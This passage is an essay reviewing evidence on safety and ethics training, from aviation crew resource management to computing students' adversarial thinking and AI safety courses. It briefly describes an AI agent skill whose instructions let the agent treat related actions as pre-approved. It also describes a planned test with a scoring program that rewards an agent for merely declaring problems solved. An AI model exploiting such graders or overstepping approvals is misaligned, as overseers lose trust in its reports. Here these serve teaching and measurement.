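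The true effect is probably smaller. Ngo and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. When a trial tested several versions of a course, they compared the version that used the most teaching methods with the control group, which may also have raised the average. Results varied widely between studies, and the vast majority of studies had no later follow-up. When there was one, they used the earliest test.

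Even so, some of these studies used stronger measures than most ethics research, because observers scored how doctors treated a patient or an actor. When a study had both these scores and doctors' ratings of themselves, the reviewers preferred the observers' scores. However, doctors who know they are being scored have a reason to show empathy, so the scores are better evidence of their skill at showing it than of whether they show it at the end of a long shift.

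A rough calculation shows what gains of this size might mean for AI. Suppose that graduates' tendency to look for failures follows a bell curve, and that only the top 20 per cent have a strong enough tendency to look unprompted. If a course raised everyone's tendency by 0.5 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 37 per cent. A gain of 0.3, near the top of the Finnish range, would raise it to 29 per cent.

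If only a third of that 0.3 lasted outside the classroom, the share would be 23 per cent, and in the replacement model the share of the whole field could never reach a quarter. A course with a small effect on habits could still be worth its modest cost, but it could not transform the field on its own.

### Crew resource management

Aviation has the longest record of trying to change how skilled, confident people behave. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. Rogers (2024) recounts in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management* that the captain had failed to accept input from the crew, and that the crew had not been assertive enough. NASA's research into other crashes had also found that most crew errors were failures of communication, decision-making or leadership.

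In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines on the problem, and many of them left intending to develop new training, which became known as cockpit resource management and later as crew resource management (CRM). Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) tell its history in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981 and based it on a course for business managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management style in seminars intended to make captains less domineering and junior crew more willing to speak up.

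Some pilots hated the seminars. They called them "charm school" and resented what they saw as attempts to manipulate their personalities. The exercises didn't always help. One popular game asked pilots to imagine being lost on the Moon and to rank the supplies they would need to survive. Some programmes also let crews practise in a flight simulator, where they could handle a complete flight without endangering anyone.

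By 1986, newer courses had begun to focus on how crews work together, with lessons on briefings, stress and breaking a chain of errors before it leads to disaster. Pilots generally accepted these more readily, though some still complained of "psycho-babble". In the 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants and maintenance staff. From 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration let airlines design their own pilot training if they built crew resource management (CRM) into it, and some airlines added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists.

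Airliners crash too rarely for accident rates to show whether any of this training worked. For example, an airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per million flights would have one accident every two years. To test reliably whether training had halved that rate, it would need about 50 accidents beforehand for comparison, or a century of flights before the training and another century after it. Helmreich and colleagues therefore relied on attitudes and on observers who sat in the cockpit during ordinary flights.

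Attitudes improved after training at several airlines. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of methods that hospitals might borrow, cites similar gains in teamwork attitudes and awareness from studies in several countries. Observations of pilots in the cockpit are better evidence because they record behaviour, and the pilots' jobs did not depend on the result. Behaviour improved where training included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But a significant share of pilots ignored what the courses had taught about using automated controls, such as checking one another's changes to the flight computer.

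A small group of pilots at every airline rejected crew resource management (CRM) entirely. Their colleagues knew who they were, and remedial training did little for these pilots. An AI laboratory should probably expect a few researchers to reject safety training too, and it would be unwise to give them the final say on a release.

More worryingly, when Helmreich and colleagues surveyed several airlines some years later, pilots who had accepted the training supported its basic ideas less than before. This happened even where pilots had received refreshers, so a lack of refreshers can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggested that managers had not backed the training and that the senior pilots who assess crews had not reinforced it, but they did not test either explanation directly.

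Helmreich and colleagues also suspected that people had forgotten what CRM was for. Crews asked to define it typically said that it was training to help them work together better, which was true but left out the purpose of working together, to catch errors before they killed anyone. Helmreich and colleagues proposed rebuilding the training around three defences against error: avoiding it, trapping it before it takes effect, and limiting the damage. At the time, nobody had tested whether the new version worked better. Their judgement of the older courses deserves some extra weight because they had spent years promoting CRM and still reported its failures.

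CRM courses also had less impact when an airline bought them from another airline instead of developing its own, and American courses had even less impact abroad. In countries where people defer strongly to authority, a junior pilot could find it disrespectful to challenge a captain, whatever the instructor said. AI laboratories differ in similar ways. A doctoral student whose visa and reference depend on one supervisor may need more than assertiveness training to challenge that supervisor.

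### What the effective programmes share

The table gives the highest outcome that each body of evidence reached.

| Training | Highest outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lessons in French schools (Boini and colleagues) | Accidents | About half the injury rate, but only 65 people for comparison |
| Safety course in Finnish schools (Nykänen and colleagues) | Stated attitude | Gains of 0.17 to 0.33 |
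| Workplace safety measures (Dyreborg and colleagues) | Accidents | Little from training alone |
| Workplace safety education (Li and colleagues) | Accidents | Fewer injuries in 17 of 35 studies |
| Workshop for Spanish doctors (González-Formoso and colleagues) | Behaviour, by their own account | More incident reports |
| Research ethics courses (Antes; Watts) | Mostly knowledge and reasoning | Gains of about 0.4 to 0.5 |
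| Writing about one's integrity (Bruton and colleagues) | Stated attitude | No benefit |
| Empathy training (Ngo and colleagues) | Observed behaviour in some studies | Gain of 0.50, probably too high |
| Crew resource management (Helmreich and colleagues) | Observed behaviour | Better with simulators and refreshers |

Practice is the most common feature of the programmes that did well. Finnish students rehearsed what to do about a dangerous colleague, pilots flew simulated flights, and the Spanish doctors recorded incidents from their own clinics. In the empathy trials, the most effective combinations usually included a lecture as well as rehearsal, presumably because people need to know what they are practising. For a course on AI failures, this suggests a short explanation followed by many hours of trying to break real systems.

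Successful programmes also tend to target a specific problem. Dyreborg and colleagues found that measures worked better when they addressed a known cause of injury than when they tried to reduce accidents in general, and CRM weakened as crews lost sight of the errors it was meant to prevent. The French lessons may be an exception because they were broader than any one job, but their result is too uncertain to outweigh the other evidence. Exercises in which students look for the same kind of failure in different systems would combine a specific target with broad training.

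Most of the better results also came from settings where something besides the course encouraged people to apply what it taught. Factories changed their machines as well as training their workers, and airlines wrote the desired behaviour into checklists. The Spanish trial trained junior doctors together with their tutors, whose example they would follow. Repetition probably helps too, judging by the cockpit observations and the ethics courses that spread out their practice. But pilots' attitudes later worsened, which shows that refreshers are not enough without support from managers.

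It is hard to tell which of these features makes training effective, because few trials have varied one at a time. Well-funded enthusiasts are likely to provide all of them, while a department that only wants to comply with a rule may provide none. A university with limited money should probably start with practice, because the evidence for it comes from the widest range of professions and a lecturer can add it to an existing course without waiting for employers to change.

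## Teaching computing students and AI researchers to look for failure

Practice only helps if people can learn to look for failure, and some computer security experts doubt that everyone can. In his 2008 essay on the security mindset, Schneier wondered how much of it is innate. Fred Schneider, a Cornell computer scientist, asked in *Cybersecurity Education in Universities* (2013) whether universities could teach adversarial thinking at all or whether only some people can develop it. He complained that the answer was "neither known nor aggressively being sought" by people who study cybersecurity education.

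Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, argue that adversarial thinking is hard to teach because it is vaguely defined, and a lecturer can't set clear goals for "thinking like a hacker". They divide it into technical knowledge, an unconventional way of seeing a system, and strategic reasoning about an opponent. This division comes from a psychologist's theory of intelligence rather than from tests on students, but it narrows the dispute over whether adversarial thinking can be taught. Universities can plainly teach people how networks and operating systems work. If any part of adversarial thinking is innate, it is more likely to be the unconventional way of seeing a system, which makes someone wonder what else the system would allow.

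The answer also matters less for AI than for security. A company hiring professional attackers wants exceptional talent. A course for AI researchers could be worthwhile if it made ordinary students somewhat more likely to look for flaws, even if the people best at finding them were born that way.

### What beginners can do when asked

Beginners are better at looking for failure than skeptics might expect. In autumn 2020, Young and Krishnamurthi added short readings and written questions to the programming assignments in an introductory course at Brown University (*Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, 2021). Most students had little or no security education. One question asked them to alter a text so that a plagiarism detector would miss the copying. Another asked how someone might abuse a feature of the class discussion forum.

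Young and Krishnamurthi analysed a sample of answers to each question, from 105 students in total. When asked how combining many people's opinions could give bad results, 22 of 25 students usefully considered other people's goals and experiences or unintended uses of the data. Students also found problems that surprised their teachers. One noticed that searching YouTube for "Donald Trump" brought up videos by news organisations, while adding his middle initial brought up his own channel.

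The students were less consistent about going beyond the question. On each of four assignments, between 3 and 13 of about 25 students ran experiments that weren't required and reflected on the results. Almost none of the answers on those assignments referred to earlier ones, which may mean that students treated each assignment as a separate puzzle. Brown is highly selective and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how well average beginners do or whether the course improved anyone.

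Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 students at a university in the American Midwest work on a simple adventure game for an hour. Only two had taken a security-related course. The game gave players a passcode so they could resume later, and the students had to stop players from cheating. The students talked through their thinking as they worked, and 13 identified at least one threat. One typed the name of a later level as the passcode and skipped straight to it.

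All 15 students had read that players would try to cheat. Yet when the researchers asked them to put the task in their own words, nine did not describe it as preventing cheating or securing the game. One of the two who saw no threat chose a design that a player could overload, reasoning that "no crazy people" would start a million games. Jensen and colleagues did not judge whether the students' defences worked, and some would have failed quickly. Three students, for example, hid the passcode with a cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount.

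Thompson, Herman and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion when they analysed students' misconceptions about cybersecurity. They found that students overgeneralised, made incorrect assumptions and generally failed to grasp how complex and subtle threats can be. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, which gave students credit for noticing any reasonable threat. Most computing students can apparently start thinking adversarially without special training, but none of this evidence shows how much they could improve with teaching.

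### Breaking things and building them

Students differ widely in how well they attack a system. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) studied 75 students in an introductory security class at New York University. Each student wrote a program to control whether a user could read, overwrite or add to a file, then received everyone's programs and wrote attacks on them. The researchers ran all 325 valid attacks against all 61 working programs. The least successful attacker broke 23 per cent of the programs and the most successful broke 92 per cent.

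The most powerful attacks targeted a type of error instead of testing one feature at a time. For example, many students had tacitly assumed that only one file would be open at a time, so an attack that opened several broke many of their programs. Looking for the assumption behind a defence seems to have been more productive than thinking up many separate tricks, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

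Students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but good attackers did not reliably write good defences. This could be because attacking is easier, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to prevent them all. Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that courses should emphasise defence more. Their evidence is limited because all the students did the same assignment, with no comparison group taught differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, a popular classroom exercise, is enough to teach students to build safer ones.

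### Looking without being asked

In all of these studies, the students had been told to look for problems. A safety mindset requires people to look without being asked, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments with passwords.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, paid 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn to write the user registration code for a social network. They told half of the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Each student had up to eight hours. Of the 20 who received the security instruction, 12 stored passwords with at least some protection. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried.

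Ignorance explains only some of these failures. Eight of the 20 uninstructed students did not know that passwords need hashing and salting, which means adding random data to each password before scrambling it. Another eight either said that security was not part of the task, said that getting the program to work mattered more, or said they knew about the need but gave no reason for ignoring it. The remaining four had tried and failed or wrongly believed their solution was secure. A lecture on hashing might have helped the first eight, but the second eight would probably have needed something else.

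The researchers found no clear link between storing passwords securely and the number of security courses a student had taken. This is weak evidence against the courses, because the sample was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. The study provides stronger evidence against relying on students' self-assessment. Of the 14 instructed students who believed they had stored passwords securely, nine said they would have done so without the instruction, but the uninstructed group's results suggest that most of those nine were wrong.

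Students in a laboratory may not bother to protect imaginary users. To check this, the same team hired freelance programmers for what looked like an ordinary job. The freelancers behaved much like the students. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that company employees did better than both groups, but their behaviour also changed when nobody mentioned security. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the freelance experiment but told participants it was research.

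In the studies so far, AI coding assistants have not removed the need for an instruction to store passwords securely. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, tested 21 students in late 2023. They told some to use an AI tool, some to store passwords securely and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. For the student studies, the table counts a solution as secure if it at least hashed the passwords.

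| Participants | Secure without a security instruction | Secure with one |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Bonn (Naiakshina and colleagues) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers (Danilova and colleagues) | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
| Students not told to use AI (Yardim and colleagues) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Students told to use AI (Yardim and colleagues) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

One student who had no security instruction asked ChatGPT for help, and it recommended a secure way to hash passwords. The student copied everything in the reply except that suggestion. The student groups are tiny, and the tools are now three years old, so newer assistants may well protect passwords whether or not the programmer cares. But Yardim and colleagues also tested 80 freelancers, and a security instruction still made their code significantly more secure.

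One sentence in the instructions had a larger effect here than any course is likely to have. So for failures that AI developers already know about, managers should ask for the precaution every time. But an instruction, like a checklist, covers only failures that somebody has foreseen. A course can easily seem to have taught the habit of looking for others when it hasn't, because students taking any exam on finding flaws know that there are flaws to find.

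### Exercises that aim at the habit

Tadayoshi Kohno's computer security course at the University of Washington partly avoids this problem. In 2008 he encouraged students to write security reviews of everyday things for a class blog. They reviewed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dormitory rooms. The student who collected her car by giving only her last name wrote about it there. Nobody had pointed her to the dealership, so she had to notice the weakness herself while doing something else. But she knew that her class was looking for weaknesses, and she might have stopped noticing them once the course ended.

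In another exercise, two professors told a cyberwarfare class to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the students protested, the professors said they expected cheating but would fail anyone they caught. Schneier, in *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012), reports that none of the 20 students got caught. One student hid the digits using Chinese characters, and another put them on a computer slide between two black ones. A third wrote them out in advance on a blank sheet and handed that in, since the professors had not issued an official form. Another learned ten digits and made up the rest, guessing correctly that nobody would check them all.

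The exercise is memorable, and it makes students question the assumptions behind an exam. But a computer science professor, Alan Kaminsky, commented under Schneier's post that the professors had no data for their claims about its benefits. He proposed asking 20 students who had done the exercise and 20 who hadn't to build a secure system a year later. Another reader objected that almost any single lesson would fail such a test, since removing one class from a degree rarely makes a visible difference. Both have a point. With 20 students in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, far more than a few hours of teaching is likely to achieve.

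In an exercise designed for AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful and difficult if run on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. Anyone who doesn't think they can do that may instead write a program that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argue about what the program would really do. Because computing power is unlimited, the new researchers can't excuse a flaw by saying that the program would never get that far. AIXI shows why it is useful to assume unlimited computing power, since the danger in its formula is easier to see if one imagines the agent working perfectly.

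This seems a good way to teach people to distinguish what a program does from what its author meant it to do. It is demanding, because someone has to be skilled enough to find the flaw and patient enough to explain it. The institute works with a few people it has already selected for this kind of reasoning, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether the exercise improves that reasoning.

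A more practical exercise uses skills, add-ons that give an AI agent written instructions and sometimes small programs to run. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, gave students three useful-looking examples and asked whether to approve, change or reject each one. One skill was supposed to save students from repeatedly confirming routine maintenance. The problem was in its written instructions, which let the agent treat related actions as already approved. A student who read only the program would have found nothing wrong, because it only looked for common files and suggested a plan.

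Students had to write a recommendation before they could run an automatic scanner, so they couldn't just copy its answer. They then revised it and compared it with other students' recommendations. Wen and colleagues noticed that students needed help to move from asking whether the code was harmful to asking what they were allowing the agent to do. This suggests that skill at finding flaws in ordinary software may not automatically carry over to AI agents, even among students on security courses.

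The evaluation is only a pilot, with no control group. Of the 22 students in the two classes, 11 completed surveys before and after the activity. These students became more confident in judging skills, and they paid more attention in their answers to what a skill could authorise. The Bonn students show why confidence is a poor measure. Still, Wen and colleagues have published all their materials, so another university could repeat the exercise with a better test.

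### What computing degrees require

Few computing degrees include much of this. The American accreditor ABET, which changed the requirements for chemical engineering, has also expected computing students to understand ethical, security and social issues, but Young and Krishnamurthi point out that it did not specify how departments should teach them. A department could therefore meet the requirement with one separate course, often late in the degree, which students might see as unrelated to programming.

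Professional societies publish model curricula that departments may choose to follow. The 2013 version made security a separate subject area but did not mention adversarial thinking by name, according to Hamman and Hopkinson. The 2023 version recommends 270 hours of core teaching, including 6 on security and 18 on society, ethics and the profession. Jensen and colleagues say that many students still graduate with little exposure to security because the courses are optional, scarce or have several prerequisites.

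Some universities put ethics inside technical courses instead. Since 2017, philosophers and computer scientists at Harvard have worked together on short ethics modules for ordinary computing classes, in a programme called Embedded EthiCS. Students might discuss discrimination in the same week that they study a machine learning algorithm that could cause it. This makes it harder to dismiss ethics as someone else's subject, and lecturers can connect each problem to a design choice that students know how to change.

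There is some evidence that these modules affect attitudes. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported in 2022 that students became more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it. But Young and Krishnamurthi reviewed efforts to teach ethics early in computing degrees and found that many had not been formally evaluated. A module on fairness may also do little to help someone notice that a training run has rewarded the wrong behaviour. Both involve thinking about harm, but they require different technical knowledge.

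Stanford's ethics review of grant proposals reaches researchers who have already finished their degrees. In a survey after its first year, all the researchers who replied said they were willing to go through it again, so they found it at least tolerable. But they resemble the group in the password experiments that received the instruction. Nobody knows whether they would ask the same questions about a project with no review, though Stanford may not need them to as long as it keeps the review in place.

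### Courses in AI safety

Anyone who wants to study AI safety can now find a textbook and a class. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which is free online and includes a chapter on safety engineering that applies ideas from other industries to AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025, in which students ran small experiments and presented them to the class. Courses like this are usually optional, so they mostly reach people who were already interested.

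Organisations outside universities train many of the others. BlueDot Impact runs online courses based on reading and small-group discussion, and says it has taught several thousand people since 2022. The mentoring programme MATS is more selective and lasts for months. It advertised 120 places for summer 2026, its largest group so far. That is about the same as the enrolment in the one introductory course at Brown, and very small compared with the number of AI researchers.

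MATS graduates often go on to work in AI safety. In a survey MATS published in 2024, 78 per cent of the alumni who replied were working on making AI systems safe. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the true share could be from 36 per cent, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90 per cent, if all were. It is probably not close to either extreme, but the 78 per cent may be too high, because people with careers in the field have more reason to answer a survey from MATS.

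Even a perfect response rate would not show what the programme had changed. Suppose that 78 per cent of all alumni work on AI safety. If 70 per cent would have done so anyway, MATS made the difference for 8 in every 100 alumni, but if only 20 per cent would have, it made the difference for 58. The first possibility should be taken seriously because applicants have usually already decided that they want to work in the field, and mentors then choose the most promising of them.

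Comparing alumni with rejected applicants doesn't solve this, since the rejected applicants were probably weaker on average. Comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed out would be fairer. MATS could do better still by holding a lottery among applicants it considers equally good. If it filled 60 places that way and followed 60 people who lost the lottery, it could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.5 standard deviations. Pooling three such rounds would lower that to about 0.3.

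Career figures also don't measure whether people have a safety mindset. Someone can work in AI safety without being good at finding flaws, and a former student who designs ordinary models and checks them carefully may count as a failure. The figures are still suitable for judging whether a programme supplies specialists, which is what MATS is for.

### A trial that could answer the question

A university consortium could test whether a course creates the habit by randomly assigning some classes to take it and others to spend the same number of hours on another technical subject. The comparison group needs a real course because extra programming practice could make anyone better at noticing mistakes. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be a realistic target, since it is near the top of the range in the Finnish school trial. The researchers would need about 175 students in each group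 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the 5 per cent significance level, if they could assign each student separately.

Assigning whole classes requires more people, because students in the same class share a lecturer and influence one another. The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between classes. With classes of $m = 25$ and a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of

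$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 24\times 0.05 = 2.2,$$

to about 385 students in each group, or 16 classes. If the researchers expect to lose touch with 30 per cent of the students within a year, they should start with 22 classes in each group, about 1,100 students altogether. Few departments have that many suitable classes, so several universities would have to take part.

The researchers could assign individual students to different versions of the homework within one class, which would need fewer people. But students compare homework, and anyone in the comparison group who heard that others were looking for flaws might start looking too. That would make the course seem less effective than it was. Assigning whole classes to one version is probably worth the extra people it requires.

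A year later, the researchers should measure what the students do when nobody mentions safety. They could follow the model of the password experiments and give each participant a paid job that seems unrelated to safety, such as finishing a system that trains and scores a customer service agent. Questionnaires would not be enough. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) reports inconsistencies in computing students' attitudes to cybersecurity, and *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) examines the gap between students' awareness and their behaviour when they use code written by language models.

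The job would contain several planted flaws. For example, some of the test questions might also appear in the training data, making the agent look better than it was, or the scoring program might give full marks whenever the agent declared a problem solved. The researchers would record whether participants checked for these flaws, fixed them or mentioned them when they handed in the work. They would then tell participants that the system had flaws and ask them to find as many as they could. The first stage measures whether participants habitually look for flaws, while the second measures their skill at finding them. If a course improved only the second result, its students would have become better at finding flaws when asked but no more likely to look for them unprompted.

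Graders should not know who took which course. They should also count false alarms, and some participants should get a version with no planted flaws, because a person who objects to everything would otherwise score well. Participants should be allowed to use AI assistants, as they would at work, and the researchers should save the conversations. The records would show whether a participant asked the assistant to look for problems, or ignored a warning, as the student in 2023 did.

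Scoring students on several tasks would be better than recording only whether they looked for flaws on a single occasion. If the course had an effect size of 0.3, the share of students who look for flaws unprompted would rise from 20 to roughly 29 per cent. Detecting that rise with a yes-or-no measure would require about 780 students in each group, twice as many as with a good continuous score.

The test requires some deception, but perhaps not much. Danilova and colleagues got similar results whether or not they told freelancers that the job was part of a study. Researchers could therefore tell participants that they are studying how people program with AI tools, as long as they explain the full purpose afterwards. A few of the Bonn students felt that the researchers had judged them unfairly, and said they would have made their code secure if asked.

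Most of the Bonn students, though, said they had learned a lot from the deception and would think about security in future jobs even if nobody mentioned it. Researchers can therefore use the test only once on each person, and would have to set aside a separate group if they also want results after three years. Lecturers could also use the idea in teaching by giving an ordinary assignment with a flaw in it and revealing the flaw only after everyone has handed in their work.

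## Whether training survives graduate school and the workplace

Students may spend perhaps forty hours in a course learning to look for flaws, followed by years in a laboratory where they could learn other habits. Airline pilots' support for crew training faded even where airlines ran refreshers, and workplace studies have found little benefit from training alone. AI graduates may get no refreshers, so whether they keep looking for flaws will depend heavily on the people they work for.

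### The hidden curriculum

*Scientific integrity in research methods* (Schoenherr, 2015) distinguishes the explicit curriculum of courses and textbooks from an implicit one, which medical educators call the hidden curriculum. *The Hidden Curriculum* (Hopkins, Saciragic and colleagues, 2016) describes it as ethical and value-based lessons that shape how new doctors later treat patients and colleagues.

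In an AI laboratory, a doctoral student might tell her supervisor that a new model beats the previous best score by three points but fails strangely on one small group of test cases. If the supervisor responds by asking how soon she can write up the score, the student will probably spend less time on the next failures, even though nobody told her to ignore them. With weekly meetings over a five-year doctorate, she could get about 250 lessons like this.

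### Engineering students who came to care less

Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, looked for an effect like this among undergraduates. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. The students rated how important various things were to a successful career (on a five-point scale) and to them personally (on a four-point scale).

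| What students rated | Scale | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1 to 5 | 4.31 | 4.19 (third year) |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 3.94 (third year) |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 3.55 (third year) |
| Improving society | 1 to 4 | 3.32 | 3.24 (fourth year) |
| Helping others in need | 1 to 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 (fourth year) |
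| Promoting racial understanding | 1 to 4 | 2.59 | 2.20 (fourth year) |

Every rating fell. The largest drop was in understanding how people use machines, which matters more for safety than most of the other items.

Cech blames the degree programmes. Students who thought in their first year that their programme took ethics and policy seriously lost less of their concern later. But that perception, together with gender and college, explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much students changed. Students who cared more may also have noticed more ethics in their courses. Because the study followed only engineers, it can't show whether students of history or biology lose their concern too.

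The journal version, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* (2014), adds that concern for the public did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs. EdTech Magazine (2013) reports that the last survey came 18 months after graduation. The two colleges with innovative teaching did no better than the two traditional ones, although some of the four emphasized ethics more than others. Cech's scale of social concern fell by about 0.3 standard deviations over the degree, roughly as much as the Finnish safety course raised students' preparedness. If the two measures are at all comparable, a good course could at most cancel out the decline.

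Later studies have not found the same decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, asked nearly the same four questions about social concern at four other American universities. Between 2015 and 2019 the average among 278 students barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95. Students ranked health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering every time, and over the four years more of them rejected the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. These students had volunteered for a long survey about ethics, and fewer than a third of those who started completed all three rounds, so they may have been unusually conscientious. The importance they gave to racial understanding rose, which Howland and colleagues connect with the national debate of those years. If so, this was a period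 effect strong enough to reverse one of the largest declines Cech found.

*Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an in-between result for 124 students at Georgia Tech. Most of their attitudes stayed about the same from 2017 to 2021, but they came to feel less professional obligation to help others, and salary came to matter more in their choice of career. They described their departments' attempts to teach social responsibility as rare and unpersuasive. Talking to friends and reading on their own seemed to help most. This fits the Finnish researchers' guess that students change their minds partly by finding out what their classmates think, and suggests that a student discussion group might do more than another compulsory module.

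*Disengaging or Disappearing* raises another possibility, that the most socially motivated students leave engineering. Departures can't explain Cech's results, because her 2010 analysis covered only students who stayed. But they could make the problem worse, since the profession would lose some of its most concerned members while the rest became less concerned. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, planned to repeat Cech's survey at five California State campuses from autumn 2025, with far more students from poorer and non-white families. For now, the evidence shows that concern can fall during an engineering degree, but not that it usually does.

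### Mentors and misconduct

The evidence on graduate school covers conduct as well as attitudes, though it comes from biomedical and social science. In 2002 Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health about eight kinds of ethically problematic behaviour. They report the answers of 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007).

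Early-career scientists who had taken research ethics training were more likely than others to report problems with how they handled data. This link may be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the training backfired. With eight kinds of behaviour tested, at least one significant link would appear about a third of the time even if training had no effect, assuming the tests were independent. Training may also help people recognise their own lapses. *Post Graduate Students' Experiences with Research Ethics* cites a study in which graduate students with more ethics training had a lower opinion of their seniors' ethics, as one would expect if training made lapses easier to see.

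Mentoring was more consistently linked with behaviour. Early-career scientists reported less misbehaviour if their mentors had discussed ethics, research practice or personal matters with them, and more if their mentors had advised them on money and professional survival. In AI, survival advice might include which weak results to leave out of a paper. But the scientists who asked for such advice may already have been struggling and cutting corners.

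The results for mid-career scientists are more encouraging for teachers. Those who had taken separate ethics courses and also studied ethics in their other training were less likely to report misbehaviour in three of the eight categories, including cutting corners. Most had presumably finished their training years earlier, so some of its effect may have lasted.

In *The Contrary Research Environment*, Anderson concludes that ethics teaching influences scientists far less than their work environment does. Many scientists see colleagues regularly break the rules, and they attribute this to competition. She wants ethics teachers to work alongside scientists in the laboratory on everyday problems such as cutting corners.

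Two randomised trials did not confirm that a senior colleague's bad example changes what students do. In *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas*, 630 students read about a realistic dilemma and chose between good practice and a questionable shortcut. In one trial, half the students also read that a postdoctoral researcher had taken the shortcut in a similar situation. In the other, half read that the supervisor had not objected to it. On a scale from −5 to 5, the postdoc's example moved answers 0.17 points towards the shortcut, and the supervisor's silence moved them 0.79 points. Both results are compatible with no effect, although the effect of the supervisor's silence could be as large as 1.9 points.

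Reading a few lines about an imaginary supervisor is a weak substitute for working five years under a real one who will write the student's references. But the trials are evidence that students do not only copy their seniors, because 37 per cent of those who read about neither colleague chose the shortcut anyway.

Supervisors can also tell students what they expect. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* distinguishes setting an example from giving explicit encouragement. In the password experiments, one sentence of instruction changed what many programmers did. A supervisor who asks every week how a result might be wrong could therefore have more influence than one who silently checks her own work.

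### Rules and willingness

Employers and governments can try to preserve a safety habit by requiring or rewarding it, or by making researchers want to keep it. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) calls requirements and incentives extrinsic measures, because they work even on researchers who don't care about safety. Intrinsic measures try to make researchers care. Baum thinks people concerned about AI have concentrated on rules and neglected motivation, although motivation often determines whether a rule succeeds.

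His examples come from outside AI. Police rarely enforce laws that require people to clean up after their dogs, but most owners obey them because they largely agree with the rule. Some people think an American ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, since burning a flag would become a protest against the ban. An AI safety rule could provoke a similar reaction if researchers saw it as an insult from people who don't understand their work.

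A rule can also weaken an existing motive. In one experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently the fine had turned an obligation to the staff into a service parents could buy. If an AI company lets a team skip a safety review by paying from its budget, engineers may also come to see the review as something they can pay to avoid rather than an obligation.

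Incentives can also undo good intentions. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems, most of them in industry or consulting. They heard that some organisations avoid looking for hazards because knowing about one could make them liable for it. One interviewee described a better incentive, a company bonus for employees who had reported a possible failure that later happened. Eight interviews can show that such practices exist but not how common they are, and 29 of the 37 people the researchers approached did not take part.

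Baum lists four ways to influence motivation: building social norms, using messengers researchers respect, framing the message attractively and stigmatizing harmful work. A warning from Geoffrey Hinton will probably persuade more AI engineers than the same warning from a campaigner. Presenting failure analysis as part of good engineering should meet less resistance than presenting it as an admission that AI is dangerous. Stigma is the riskiest of the four, because researchers who feel accused may defend their work more stubbornly or stop talking to their accusers.

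### Why AI is a difficult field for safety culture

David Manheim, who works on AI policy, argued in a 2023 preprint that a safety culture would be hard to build in AI. AI researchers don't agree on what they are trying to prevent, unlike people in industries with a strong safety culture, who usually do. Pilots and plant operators also face the danger themselves, while the harm from AI is mostly rare, in the future or suffered by someone else. Safety cultures elsewhere rely on routines such as checklists and drills to keep people alert, but these routines suit few AI risks.

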